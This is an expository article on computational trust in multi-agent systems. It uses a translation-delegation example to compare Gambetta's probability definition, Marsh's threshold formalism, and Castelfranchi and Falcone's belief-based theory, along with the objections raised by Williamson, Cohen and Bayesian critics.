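# Trust and Reputation in Agent Systems: Castelfranchi and Falcone's Account of Trust as a Decision to Accept Risk

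## Background: delegation between agents, and trust as a probability before 1998

In computer science, research on trust and reputation examines how one program can decide whether to rely on another program that its owner does not control. The subject developed in the early 1990s within distributed artificial intelligence, the study of how several artificial agents solve problems together, and drew heavily on psychology, sociology and philosophy. Reputation systems gather reports about how an agent has behaved and compute a score from them. Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, cognitive scientists at Italy's National Research Council in Rome, argued from 1998 that trust is a structure of beliefs and goals that can lead an agent to accept a risk, rather than just a score.

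Suppose a software agent needs a document translated before it can continue a task for its owner. It can translate the document itself, but poorly, or send it to a second agent that advertises a translation service and that it has never dealt with.

The two meet in an open multi-agent system, a shared environment such as an online marketplace, where programs with different authors and owners come and go and nobody vouches for all of them. Early designers mostly assumed that agents could be trusted. Jeffrey Rosenschein, one of the field's pioneers, wrote in 1985 that his model needed trustworthy agents and would need further development to handle "shades of untrustworthy behaviour". Marsh (1994) quotes this passage in *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept* as an example of an assumption made across the field, and objects that the assumption holds only in a laboratory.

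The agent that needs the translation is the trustor, and the agent that offers it is the trustee. The trustor's goal, the state of affairs it works towards, is a usable translation. Its beliefs are what it takes to be true, for instance that its own translations are poor. It forms an intention when it settles on a course of action and arranges its other activities to fit. If it settles on using the trustee, it delegates, meaning that it makes the trustee's action part of its own plan. It then stops translating and schedules its next step for when the finished text should arrive.

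From then on, the translator can let it down. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of trust, a trustor risks at least that the trustee will fail to do what the trustor depends on it to do. The trustor can reduce this risk by monitoring or constraining the trustee, though past some point monitoring replaces trust. In the translation case, the trustor can do little monitoring, because an agent that translates badly is poorly placed to check a translation.

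The trustor must estimate how likely the translator is to do good work, and then decide whether to depend on that work. The decision depends on more than the estimate. A 90% chance of good work may be ample for a holiday leaflet but far too low for a contract on which the owner could lose a great deal of money, even with the same translator. A trustor may also use a translator that it gives no better than an even chance of doing good work, because its own translation would be worthless.

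### Gambetta's definition

Scholars had defined trust both as a choice and as an estimate well before anyone programmed it. The psychologist Morton Deutsch described a choice, in a definition of 1962 that Marsh reports as more widely accepted than many. Someone faces a path that may end well or badly; the outcome depends on what another person does; and the bad ending would do more harm than the good one would do good. Whoever takes the path makes a trusting choice. (Two later writers, Golembiewski and McConkie, weakened the last condition in 1975: the possible loss is only sometimes greater than the possible gain.)

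Gambetta's definition describes an estimate, and it was the one that fitted the needs of computer scientists. Gambetta, in *Trust* (2000), the electronic edition of a collection that Basil Blackwell first published in 1988, closes the volume with a chapter of his own called "Can We Trust Trust?". There he defines trust as "a particular level of the subjective probability" with which one agent expects another agent, or a group of agents, to perform a particular action. He adds two conditions. The agent makes its assessment before it can monitor the action, or regardless of whether it will ever be able to. And the action must bear on what the agent itself is going to do. In symbols, the trust of agent *x* in agent *y* for an action *a* is

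$$P_x(y \text{ performs } a), \qquad 0 \le P_x \le 1.$$

The subscript shows whose subjective probability it is, since two trustors with different experience can give the same translator 0.9 and 0.4 without either being mistaken. Under the second condition, a trustor with nothing to translate has no trust in the translator in Gambetta's sense, however good its opinion of the translator.

Defining trust as a probability appeals to people who build software. A probability is a single number, which a program can store, update after each job and compare across rival translators. The mathematics for combining it with gains and losses already existed. The definition also does not depend on the trustee's mental states, so it applies unchanged to a person, a company or a program.

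Gambetta wrote that people act on their trust when the probability is above a threshold, and he expected that threshold to shift with temperament and with the stakes. He borrowed an example from the political scientist Robert Axelrod, in which a soldier walks about in a trench in full view of the enemy, relying on an unspoken truce. The soldier needs an extremely high degree of trust, because being wrong would be far worse than lying low. Gambetta also saw that people sometimes have to trust blindly because the alternatives are worse, which is roughly the position of a trustor whose own translation is unusable. He did not provide a way to calculate any of this. Marsh, who found the chapter when his own work was well under way, was struck by the similarities but remarked that Gambetta had not developed the use of values concretely.

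### Marsh's model

Marsh's doctoral thesis, which he submitted to the University of Stirling in April 1994, supplied the calculation. As far as he could tell, nobody had offered a formalism for trust before, or suggested how to implement one. PosoMAS's *Bibliography for Trust and Reputation in Multi-Agent Systems*, a reading list for designers of such systems, includes the thesis among the seminal works.

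The model has three quantities called trust. Basic trust, written $T_x$, is the trustor's general disposition to trust, based on all its past experience. General trust, $T_x(y)$, is its trust in one particular agent across all situations. Situational trust, $T_x(y,\alpha)$, is its trust in that agent in one situation $\alpha$. For example, Marsh would trust his brother to drive him to the airport but not to fly the plane.

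Each quantity runs from −1 up to, but not including, +1. Negative values stand for distrust. Zero can mean, among other things, that the trustor has no information or that it has looked at the evidence and remains impartial. Marsh excludes +1 because it would stand for blind trust, which he does not count as trust because an agent that trusts blindly has stopped considering the other agent at all.

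The trustor computes its situational trust as a product:

$$T_x(y,\alpha) = \widehat{T_x(y)} \times U_x(\alpha) \times I_x(\alpha)$$

Here $U_x(\alpha)$ is utility, what the trustor stands to gain from the situation, and $I_x(\alpha)$ is importance, how much the situation matters to the trustor at the time. Marsh illustrates the difference with a dice game in Las Vegas. The utility of winning may be enormous, but the importance of the game is negligible because no rational player expects to win. Loading the dice in the player's favour greatly increases the importance but leaves the utility unchanged. The hat on general trust marks an estimate the trustor makes from memory. An optimist uses the highest value of trust it remembers having had in the other agent, a pessimist the lowest, and a realist the mean.

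The trustor then needs something to compare the result with. Marsh calls it the cooperation threshold:

$$\text{Threshold}_x(y,\alpha) = \frac{\text{Perceived risk}_x(\alpha)}{\text{Perceived competence}_x(y,\alpha) + \widehat{T_x(y)}} \times I_x(\alpha)$$

The trustor cooperates if situational trust exceeds the threshold. Marsh's examples concern agents that have to move furniture too heavy for one of them, but the same rule applies to delegation. Higher risk raises the threshold, while competence and general trust lower it. Importance also raises it, because Marsh assumes for most of the thesis that an important job must not be done badly.

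In the translation case, the trustor would gain a good deal from a proper translation (utility 0.8), and the job matters to it (importance 0.8). It has no history with the translator, so it uses its basic trust, as an agent does with a stranger in one of Marsh's examples. This trustor is a trusting one, with a basic trust of 0.7. It puts the risk at 0.5. The translator can show membership of a professional body, which Marsh accepts as evidence of competence, and the trustor puts the translator's competence at 0.8.

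$$T_x(y,\alpha) = 0.7 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.448$$

$$\text{Threshold}_x(y,\alpha) = \frac{0.5}{0.8 + 0.7} \times 0.8 \approx 0.267$$

Trust is well above the threshold, so the trustor sends the document. Computational trust before 1998 thus included decisions as well as estimates, since Marsh's agents decide for themselves and take the stakes into account.

### What moves the decision

The next table changes the case in one respect at a time, except for its last row, where two inputs change.

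| Change to the case | Situational trust | Threshold | Trustor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.448 | 0.267 | delegates |
| Importance falls to 0.4 | 0.224 | 0.133 | delegates |
| Utility falls to 0.4 | 0.224 | 0.267 | translates itself |
| General trust falls to 0.45 | 0.288 | 0.320 | translates itself |
| Threshold divides by competence alone | 0.448 | 0.500 | translates itself |
| General trust −0.7, competence 0.2 | −0.448 | −0.800 | delegates |

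Importance turns out to do no work. It multiplies both sides of the comparison, so for any importance above zero it cancels, and the trustor delegates exactly when

$$U_x(\alpha) \times \widehat{T_x(y)} > \frac{\text{Perceived risk}_x(\alpha)}{\text{Perceived competence}_x(y,\alpha) + \widehat{T_x(y)}}.$$

This is awkward because Marsh introduced importance to capture something that utility leaves out. In one of his furniture examples, an agent declines to cooperate, with situational trust of 0.17 against a threshold of 0.243, and Marsh connects the high threshold with the importance of the job. But the agent would have declined at any importance, because its remembered trust in the other mover is only 0.25, compared with 0.63 in the previous example. When importance is zero, situational trust and the threshold are both zero. Marsh writes that the agent will then always cooperate, but his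 rule requires trust to be strictly greater than the threshold, so the agent would decline.

Marsh also offers a variant for urgent jobs, in which importance moves into the denominator of the threshold and so affects the decision. With this variant, the original translation case has a threshold of about 0.417, and the trustor still delegates. If importance drops to 0.4, the threshold rises to 0.833 and the trustor does not delegate. Marsh meant the variant to make agents readier to cooperate when time is short, but he points out that for the same importance it produces higher thresholds than the standard formula, because dividing by a number below one makes the result larger.

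The utility row raises a different problem. As a decision it makes sense, since a trustor with less to gain should be less willing to run the risk. As a statement about trust in the translator it is peculiar, because the translator is exactly as able and as honest as before. Marsh's situational trust is really a measure of willingness, with an estimate of the translator inside it. His explanations of the numbers slide between the two. In one chapter the values are subjective probabilities of trustworthy behaviour by the trustee, much as in Gambetta. In the next, a value is the probability that the *trustor* will behave as if it trusts. The first of these is a forecast about the translator and the second a forecast about the agent that is making up its mind. (Neither can be negative, and Marsh's scale runs down to −1.)

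General trust enters twice, in situational trust and in the threshold. Marsh's first version of the threshold divided risk by competence alone. He came to think this too restrictive, because competence on its own seemed a shallow notion and because psychological findings suggested that low trust should make cooperation less likely, so he added general trust. He was not happy with the result and said that further work might remove the term. *And so, to Calculations*, a chapter of his later textbook, removes it and divides by competence alone. In the translation case, this change raises the threshold from 0.267 to 0.5, so the trustor keeps the document instead of handing it over.

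The last row shows the case that worried Marsh, in which the trustor strongly distrusts the translator and thinks it incompetent. The denominator is then negative, so the threshold drops to −0.8 and a situational trust of −0.448 exceeds it. Marsh's table of extreme values includes such cases, and he calls the behaviour "clearly nonsensical". When competence and distrust balance, the denominator is zero and the threshold is undefined. The later chapter deals with both problems by dropping the term and restricting the threshold to between 0 and 1.

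Something similar happens in the formula for situational trust. If a job would harm the trustor, and the trustor distrusts the agent that might do it, the formula multiplies two negative values and gives positive trust. Marsh charitably interprets this as trusting an unreliable agent to fail at something one does not want, and calls the approach Machiavellian. He also concedes that this happens because he chose multiplication, and that another algebra would give different results.

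### Where the inputs come from

One can repair an algebra. It is harder to say why general trust in the translator should be 0.7 in the first place.

For a stranger, Marsh derives the trust value from the trustor. General trust defaults to basic trust, and without a professional body to go by, perceived competence is basic trust multiplied by importance. If the translator had no membership, its competence would be 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, which gives a threshold of about 0.317, and the trustor would still delegate. A second trustor with a basic trust of 0.45 would reach 0.288 against a threshold of 0.494 and refuse. The two trustors reach opposite decisions about the same agent and the same document without using any facts about the translator. Marsh suggests that an agent that knows nothing about a situation can even estimate the risk from how far it trusts itself to make that sort of judgement.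 In the case where trust matters most, the formula therefore turns the trustor's disposition into a decision that looks like an assessment of the stranger. This may still be a fair description of what people do with strangers, and a program needs some starting value.

Once the two agents have dealt with each other, the model can base its estimates on evidence. It estimates competence as the average of the trustor's experience in similar jobs, and general trust rises after good encounters and falls after bad ones. Marsh wants an especially large fall when the trustor has helped the other agent in the past and gets nothing back. He does not specify how large, and his experiments add or subtract a percentage, which he describes as unsatisfactory in the long run. Limited memory also causes a problem for optimists, who rely on the best value they can remember. When that encounter drops out of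 memory, an optimist's trust collapses even though the other agent has done nothing.

Agents may also interpret the same number differently. If one trustor tells another that it trusts the translator at 0.5, the second may think this is high praise when the first meant it as average. Marsh considers replacing the numbers with labelled bands, in which 0.7 counts as "high medium trust", but finds that agents will interpret the labels differently too, and that the bands hide small differences between good translators. The same problem arises when combining many agents' opinions into a reputation score.

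Marsh's rule also has no term for the trustor's alternative. In the translation case, the trustor could use its own bad translation, and its choice ought to depend on how bad that would be. Marsh says that pressure to get a job done should show up in the utility, the risk and the importance, so a designer could work the alternative in by hand, but the formulas don't specify how. Where an agent must cooperate and its trust still falls short, Marsh proposes what he calls a safety net, in which the agents proceed bit by bit, one monitors the other, they negotiate, or they rely on the threat of sanctions. A wary trustor could send the translator one page at a time, which is sensible and changes the risk but doesn't establish whether the trust was too low to begin with.

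Marsh claimed only that an agent using his formalism would behave *as if* it had considered the matter with real trust, not that its workings matched those of real trust. He hoped that others would correct the model, and it is explicit enough to argue with line by line. But a trustor using it canngive reasons for its trust, only further numbers. Suppose that the translation comes back unusable. The translator may not have known the subject, may have taken the fee and not bothered, or may have lost its connection halfway through. Marsh knew that such differences matter, since he discusses the sociologist Bernard Barber, who had separated the expectation that someone will perform competently from the expectation that they will put another's interests before their own. In the threshold, though, Marsh adds competence and general trust together, so plenty of one makes up for a lack of the other,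 and a failed connection counts only as a little more risk. The trustor lowers its trust in the translator without recording which belief about the translator was false. Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory of 1998 starts from those beliefs.

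## The beliefs that make up trust, and why they are not one probability (1998–2000)

Castelfranchi and Falcone presented their theory in Paris in July 1998, at an international conference on multi-agent systems (MAS). *Principles of trust for MAS* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 1998) described trust as a mental state that includes particular beliefs and goals, explained how it leads to delegation, and derived from it a number that an agent can use in deciding whether to delegate. Two years later, *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2000) used the theory to argue against definitions like Gambetta's, which by then dominated economics and game theory and were spreading through artificial intelligence and electronic commerce.

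### An agent that trusts must want something

On this theory, only an agent with goals and beliefs can trust. The trustor needs a goal because it trusts the translator for something it wants, here a usable translation, and without a goal it could not be disappointed. It needs beliefs because trust consists of beliefs about the translator and the job. A website that shows an average customer rating of 4.7 out of 5 beside the translator's name does not trust the translator, because it has no document to translate and loses nothing if the work is bad. The trustor can come to trust the translator after reading the rating, but only by forming its own beliefs.

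The trustee does not need goals or beliefs. People rely on tools, and the 1998 paper analyses reliance on objects before turning to trust that involves morality and reputation. A trustor could rely on a simple dictionary program in the same way. The trustor would need to form fewer beliefs, because the program has no intentions that could change.

The condition on the trustor looks too strict. A ten-line script that sends every document to the same service depends on that service as much as any planning agent does, yet it represents no goals and holds no beliefs. *Trust Theory* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2010), a book that reprints the 1998 paper, makes some room for such cases by allowing for routine and automatic trust, in which the same components are only tacit. It treats the explicit version as an ideal type. But even tacit beliefs are hard to find in ten lines of code, and it is simpler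 to say that whoever wrote the script trusts the service.

### Evaluation, decision and act

The marketing scholar Sandro Castaldo reviewed 72 definitions of trust from the 1960s to the 1990s and found it described as an expectation, a belief, a willingness and an attitude. Castelfranchi and Falcone start from his survey but object that counting terms does not explain how they fit together. It leaves unexplained why some writers call trust a belief and others a decision, when a decision is not a kind of belief.

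Castelfranchi and Falcone use the word "trust" for several layers of one thing. Trust as an evaluation is what the trustor thinks of the translator for this job and expects from it. This is core trust, and the trustor can have it without sending a document. Trust as a decision is the trustor's intention to rely on the translator. Trust as an act is the reliance itself, which begins when the trustor sends the document and stops working on its own version. The 2010 book adds the social relation that the act creates between the two agents. Each layer presupposes the one before it, but the trustor can stop at any of them. It may think highly of the translator and still do the work itself to save the fee, or decide to send the document and then find that its owner no longer needs it translated.

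A trustor's evaluation of the translator is a matter of degree, but its decision about any given document is binary, because its trust is either sufficient or insufficient. Marsh's situational trust combined evaluation and decision. For Castelfranchi and Falcone, a drop in the value of the translation can change the decision but not the evaluation.

Deutsch's definition covers only the choice, and only when the possible harm outweighs the possible gain. Castelfranchi and Falcone call this restriction arbitrary. Greater risk requires greater trust, but everyday decisions with small risks also require some, and trust does not suddenly begin at a particular level of risk. The definition also leaves out the trustor's reasons for expecting a good result.

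Castelfranchi and Falcone have a related objection to a definition by Michael Bacharach and Gambetta, in which trusting someone to do something gives him a selfish reason not to do it. Partners in a joint plan rely on each other even though they want the same outcome. A translator that hopes to show off its skill has every motive to do well, and being trusted gives it the opportunity. It may still not be good enough, and a definition based on temptation does not cover that risk.

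### The seven beliefs

The 2000 paper lists seven beliefs. Competence and disposition are the core of trust in the trustee.

The competence belief is that the translator can produce what the trustor needs. It concerns a particular document and purpose, so a trustor may not hold it about a translator of novels when the document is a contract. The disposition belief is that the translator will actually do the work. A trustor can hold either belief without the other, since a translator may be known as excellent but often late, or as punctual but inaccurate.

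The dependence belief concerns the trustor's own position. In its strong form, the trustor believes it needs the translator, as it would if it could not read the language. In its weak form, the trustor believes only that relying on the translator is better than not relying on it. The trustor in the translation case holds the weak form, because it can translate the document itself, though badly. The theory therefore includes a belief about this alternative, which Marsh's rule had no term for.

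The fulfilment belief is that the goal will be achieved, in this case thanks to the translator. Castelfranchi and Falcone call this "trust that", as opposed to trust *in* somebody. A trustor can have the first without the second, such as when they feel sure that a usable translation will arrive by Friday because one always has, but have no idea who produces it.

The remaining beliefs apply when the trustee has a mind. The willingness belief is that the translator has decided to do the job and intends to do it. The persistence belief is that the translator will keep this intention and not drop the document halfway through when a better-paid one arrives. The self-confidence belief is that the translator *knows* it can do the job, so an incompetent translator's boasts do not satisfy it. Castelfranchi and Falcone write that "it is difficult to trust someone who does not trust himself". A competent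 translator that doubts its legal vocabulary may refuse a contract or pass it on to somebody worse.

The seven beliefs are not all equally basic. Willingness and persistence spell out what disposition means for a trustee that forms intentions, and the trustor infers fulfilment from its other beliefs. The list also omits any belief about outside circumstances, such as whether the network connection needed to deliver a translation is working. Castelfranchi and Falcone add that belief when they discuss the surrounding conditions, and it appears in their formula.

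Forming these beliefs requires the trustor to have what psychologists call a theory of mind, a working picture of what another agent wants, thinks and intends. Other researchers at the time were modelling trust as something an agent learns from its own past dealings. Castelfranchi and Falcone accept past dealings as an important source of these beliefs, but add observation, reasoning, social stereotypes, what others say, and reputation. Reputation is therefore evidence for trust on their account, but a bare score is rather poor evidence because it does not indicate which belief it supports. Customers may have given the translator its 4.7 for the quality of its prose or only for its speed.

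### From beliefs to a number

Marsh had given trust a number too, and Castelfranchi and Falcone had no objection to numbers as such. They objected to numbers that somebody introduces without first defining what they measure. Their own number, the degree of trust, comes from the strength of the trustor's beliefs:

$$\mathrm{DoT}_{XY\tau} = \mathrm{DoC}_X[\mathrm{Opp}_Y(\alpha,g)] \times \mathrm{DoC}_X[\mathrm{Ability}_Y(\alpha)] \times \mathrm{DoC}_X[\mathrm{WillDo}_Y(\alpha,g)]$$

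Here $X$ is the trustor, $Y$ the trustee and $\tau$ the task, which consists of an action $\alpha$ (translating) and the goal $g$ that it should bring about (a usable translation). DoC stands for degree of credibility, the strength with which the trustor holds a belief. The three beliefs are that the trustee will have the opportunity to act, that it is able to, and that it will. When the trustee is a cognitive agent, the last of these splits again:

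$$\mathrm{DoC}_X[\mathrm{WillDo}_Y(\alpha,g)] = \mathrm{DoC}_X[\mathrm{Intend}_Y(\alpha,g)] \times \mathrm{DoC}_X[\mathrm{Persist}_Y(\alpha,g)]$$

Suppose the trustor puts opportunity at 0.9, ability at 0.9, intention at 0.8 and persistence at 0.75. Performance is then 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, and the degree of trust is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.486.

The formula multiplies its terms, whereas Marsh's threshold added them, so an ability close to zero brings the whole degree of trust close to zero, however keen the translator is. The formula also separates the three failures that Marsh's trustor could not tell apart. The ability figure falls if the translator did not know the subject, the intention figure falls if it took the fee and did nothing, and the opportunity figure falls if the connection was lost.

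The formula has no factor for dependence or self-confidence, though both are on the list of beliefs. Without a factor for dependence, the quality of the trustor's own translation does not affect the degree of trust, so the decision rule has to account for it later. Self-confidence can affect the degree of trust only through the other factors.

Castelfranchi and Falcone also want each degree of credibility, a single number, to express both how probable a fact is and how far the trustor trusts its own belief about it. A value of 0.6 for performance might come from a hundred completed jobs, or from one anonymous comment that the trustor only half believes. The formula treats the two cases alike, although one more job should change the value far more in the second case than in the first.

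The model's level of detail also affects the result. A trustor that assigns 0.9 to anything it is fairly sure of gets 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 for a tool and 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 for a cognitive agent, which has one more factor. To reach the same trust, it would have to be surer of intention and persistence separately than it was of performance as a whole.

### Are the beliefs independent?

Castelfranchi and Falcone assume that the degrees of credibility are independent of one another. Multiplying them requires this assumption, because the product of two events' probabilities is the probability of both only if neither event makes the other more or less likely.

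Their own theory gives reasons to doubt the assumption. Just before introducing the formula, they write that a trustor confident in the trustee's powers will also trust it to create opportunities and deal with outside problems. They add that the trustor's view of the surroundings may change its view of the trustee. The trustee's self-confidence also links the beliefs, since a translator that doubts its ability is less likely to intend to do the job or to persist with it.

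With opportunity at 0.9, ability at 0.9 and performance at 0.6, as before, the true probability of success could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, depending on how the failures overlap. It is 0.4 if the three kinds of failure never coincide, because their probabilities then add up to 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.6. It is 0.6 if the rarer failures happen only when performance also fails. The product, 0.486, is about halfway between these limits. The range widens quickly as the trustor's confidence falls. With all three beliefs at 0.5, the product is 0.125, but the true probability could be anything from 0 to 0.5.

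When the beliefs depend on each other, the formula can give a probability that is too low or too high. Suppose, ignoring the connection, that half the translators are professionals and half are shams. A professional has a 0.95 chance of being able to do the job and, independently, a 0.95 chance of carrying it through. For a sham, both figures are 0.25. A trustor that cannot tell them apart puts ability and performance at 0.6 each, and the formula gives 0.36. The true chance is the average of 0.95 × 0.95 and 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.48. Suppose instead that the able translators are in such demand that they neglect small jobs, while the poor ones are eager for work, so each translator has a 0.95 chance on one factor and 0.25 on the other. Ability and performance still average 0.6 and the formula still gives 0.36, but the true chance is 0.95 × 0.25, or about 0.24.

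There is a way to save the multiplication. The trustor could estimate ability on the assumption that the translator has the opportunity, and performance on the assumption that it has both the opportunity and the ability. The product is then exact, by the ordinary chain rule of probability:

$$P(O, A, W) = P(O) \times P(A \mid O) \times P(W \mid O, A)$$

where $O$, $A$ and $W$ stand for opportunity, ability and performance. A trustor with conditional estimates can no longer revise one belief and leave the rest alone, however. If it learns that the translator is more skilled than it thought, it may also have to reconsider how likely an agent that skilled is to finish the job.

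Under either reading, the performance factor is better understood as the chance that the trustee, say a translator, makes a sustained attempt, as its split into intention and persistence suggests. Castelfranchi and Falcone describe it as belief in the trustee's "actual performance". Taken literally, that would make the formula count ability twice, because a translator that produces a good translation must have been able to do so.

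### Two translators with the same degree of trust

Suppose the trustor is choosing between two translators, both skilled (ability 0.9). The first has a good connection (opportunity 0.9) but may well not bother with the job (performance 0.6). The second is conscientious (performance 0.9) but has a poor connection (opportunity 0.6). The degree of trust is 0.486 in both cases.

Castelfranchi and Falcone separate internal trust, which is confidence in the trustee's ability and will, from external trust, which is confidence in the conditions around the trustee. Internal trust is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 for the half-hearted translator and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the badly connected one. External trust is 0.9 for the half-hearted translator and 0.6 for the badly connected one. The next table shows the results of two remedies, each of which removes one source of doubt.

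| Case | Opportunity | Ability | Performance | Degree of trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-hearted translator | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.486 |
| Half-hearted, with a perfect connection | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.540 |
| Half-hearted, with full commitment | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.810 |
| Badly connected translator | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.486 |
| Badly connected, with a perfect connection | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.810 |
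| Badly connected, with full commitment | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.540 |

A second network line would be worth paying for with the badly connected translator but would do little for the half-hearted one, which might do better with a bonus on delivery. For low external trust, Castelfranchi and Falcone recommend guarantees, protection against interference, and better rules and infrastructure. For low internal trust, they recommend working on the trustee's motivation and attitude to the trustor, or on its competence and self-confidence. A trustor that had stored only the figure 0.486 would have no basis for choosing between the bonus and the network line.

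The distinction between internal and external factors is less sharp than it appears in the table. Castelfranchi and Falcone count the trustee's ability to recognise, exploit and create opportunities as part of trust *in* the trustee. A careful translator with a poor connection would keep a backup connection, and a trustor might reasonably blame a translator that didn't. Some of what the trustor lists under opportunity could therefore belong under ability.

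Good conditions also reduce the internal trust that a trustor needs. If a marketplace holds the fee until the customer accepts the work, a trustor can use a translator it would otherwise avoid, while a trustor that is very sure of its translator can do without such a marketplace. A trustor that relies on the marketplace to hold the fee now trusts the marketplace as well as the translator, so Castelfranchi and Falcone do not conclude that contracts or surveillance replace trust where it is missing.

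### Williamson's objection

All this effort would be wasted if the concept of trust added nothing to the concept of risk. Oliver Williamson, the leading figure in transaction cost economics, thought that it added nothing, at least in business. Transaction cost economics explains contracts and firms as ways of reducing the costs and hazards of dealing with others. Williamson's *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization* (1993) argued that economists and sociologists were using "trust" as another word for calculated risk and should stop.

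One of his examples concerns a Norwegian shipowner who needed £200,000 to pay an Amsterdam shipyard for repairs. The shipowner telephoned the merchant bank Hambros in London, and a manager lent him the money without a contract. The sociologist James Coleman had used the case to illustrate trust, but Cohen (2014) points out in *Genuine, non-calculative trust with calculative antecedents* that Coleman had also explained the loan as a bet that a rational person takes whenever the odds are good enough for the sums involved. Williamson accepted this explanation and refined it by adding that Hambros knew more about this shipowner than other banks did and had the best prospect of future business with him. He argued that once the calculation has explained the loan, mentioning trust as well "merely muddies the waters". Williamson held that "calculative trust is a contradiction in terms", and reserved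 the word "trust" for relations between family, friends and lovers.

The 2000 paper attributes Williamson's remarks to his 1985 book, *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*. This must be a mistake, because the remarks respond to Gambetta's 1988 chapter and Coleman's 1990 book, and Cohen quotes two of them from page 463 of the 1993 article. The page numbers in the 2000 paper, 251 to 274, don't match the article either, which begins on page 453 of its journal. They probably come from *The mechanisms of governance* (Williamson, 1996), which includes a chapter with the same title as the article. The mistake does not affect the argument.

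Castelfranchi and Falcone begin by conceding that if trust is only a subjective probability, as they say it is in Gambetta's definition, then Williamson is right that the notion is redundant and even misleading, and that social scientists should drop it. Their defence of trust therefore depends on showing that it contains more than a probability.

Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that risk is about an outcome, whereas trust is about a person and includes a picture of that person's abilities, motives and character. Distrust likewise involves suspicion of a person as well as a pessimistic forecast. They illustrate this with another of Williamson's cases, in which a girl accepts a young man as an escort and risks being assaulted. Williamson had attributed her choice to a miscalculation, or to her failure to think of a polite refusal in time. Castelfranchi and Falcone imagine that the girl has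 an anxious father, Mr Brown, and a brother who goes to the same school as the escort. Mr Brown would ask his son about the escort's upbringing, character and morals, not for the probability of an assault.

Castelfranchi and Falcone think that Williamson's framework cannot explain why those things matter when the escort's artistic talent and the colour of his car do not, because it takes the probability as given. They also doubt that it can explain how anyone might change the probability. An economist can describe a promise or a social norm as a reward or penalty attached to one of the escort's options, but this leaves out how learning of a norm gives someone a new goal. It also leaves out training, which makes a person better at a job without making the job more attractive.

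The example is a good objection to the view that a single number is all there is to know about the escort, but a weaker one to Williamson. His definition of calculativeness, which Cohen quotes, requires the parties to know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and also to take cost-effective steps to reduce the hazards. To take such steps, they must have some idea of where the hazards come from. Mr Brown's questions could therefore be part of the calculation, and Williamson could agree that they are good questions without calling them trust.

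Castelfranchi and Falcone make a better argument when they discuss parsimony. Williamson argues against the word "trust" on the grounds that economics can explain the same events with fewer concepts. Castelfranchi and Falcone reply that a description can only be sufficient for some purpose. Transaction cost economics may be enough to explain why Hambros made the loan, but a psychologist who wants to predict what would have changed the manager's mind needs to know what he believed about the shipowner. Anyone building an agent that must choose between a bonus and a network line needs the same kind of information.

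Cohen defends Williamson's claim that the word "trust" is redundant, but separates what trust is from why people trust. A banker might lend because of a careful calculation, a shared identity or a gut feeling. If trust means holding favourable expectations or being willing to take a risk, it remains a calculative relation in all these cases, and the word adds nothing. This distinction creates a difficulty for Castelfranchi and Falcone, whom Cohen does not discuss. The escort's upbringing and morals look like reasons for trusting him, so a critic could say that Castelfranchi and Falcone have described the causes of a probability estimate and called them trust.

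Cohen defends the concept of trust differently. On his account, trusting someone to do something means relying on their *commitment* to do it, which creates a moral obligation. A firm that forgoes a contract because its partner stands to profit from the deal is betting on the partner. If it forgoes the contract because the partner gave its word, it trusts the partner, even if it had calculated reasons for accepting that word. Enforceable contracts are therefore incompatible with trust, at least for the part of the deal they cover, whereas Castelfranchi and Falcone reject any such exclusion in their general concept. Cohen's account gives "trust" a meaning that "risk" does not capture, but it fits people and firms much better than translation programs, which can accept a job but can hardly have moral obligations.

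### A Bayesian reply

Another critic, a Bayesian, could accept every distinction that Castelfranchi and Falcone draw and still deny that trust goes beyond probability. Bayesians treat degrees of belief as probabilities and revise them as evidence comes in. They can model the translator with separate variables for opportunity, ability and performance rather than a single probability. Bayesian networks, which represent how such variables affect one another, were a standard tool in artificial intelligence well before 2000.

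A trustor can use a model of this kind to assign blame for a failure. Suppose the half-hearted translator's work comes back unusable. If the three beliefs are independent, the chance of failure was 1 − 0.486 = 0.514. Given that the job failed, the chance that the translator did not make a proper attempt is 0.4 / 0.514, or about 78%. The chance that the connection failed is 0.1 / 0.514, or about 19%, and the figure for ability is the same. (The figures add up to more than 100% because several things can go wrong at once.) For the badly connected translator, the 78% figure applies to the connection instead. The trustor can therefore choose which belief to revise using only probabilities.

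A Bayesian can also explain Mr Brown's questions. Mr Brown asks about the escort's character because the answer would change his estimate of what the escort intends, and he ignores the colour of the car because it would not affect that estimate. Asking his son for a single probability would be a poor way to gather evidence, since Mr Brown could not tell how much of the figure was based on things he himself already knew. If the network's arrows represent causes, the model can also predict the effect of training the translator or buying it a second line, as in the table of remedies above.

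Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik (2019), in *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*, took this route in earnest. They considered Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory intuitive but lacking in rigorous semantics, and built a probabilistic logic with one operator for trust in an agent's competence and another for trust in its disposition. The logic describes what agents may do over time, and includes changes in their goals and intentions. For the simple case in which agents' mental states settle how they act, the two quantities behind statements of the form "trusts with probability at least *q*" are roughly

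$$\text{competence trust} = \sum_s b(s) \max_{i \in C(s)} P(\psi \mid s, i)$$

$$\text{disposition trust} = \sum_s b(s) \min_{i \in D(s)} P(\psi \mid s, i)$$

Here $\psi$ is the successful completion of the task, $s$ is a history that the trustor thinks may have led to the present, and $b(s)$ is the probability the trustor gives it. $C(s)$ contains the intentions that the trustee *could* adopt, and $D(s)$ those that it might *really* adopt. Competence trust is thus an average of best cases, and disposition trust is an average of worst cases.

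Suppose careful work by the translator succeeds with probability 0.9 and hurried work with probability 0.2. The trustor assigns probability 0.6 to the translator being in a state of mind in which it will certainly be careful, and 0.4 to one in which it may hurry. Competence trust is 0.9, because the translator could always choose to be careful. Disposition trust is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. Both figures already include ability, so multiplying them, as in the 2000 formula, would count it twice. The logic also does not require the assumption that ability and will are independent.

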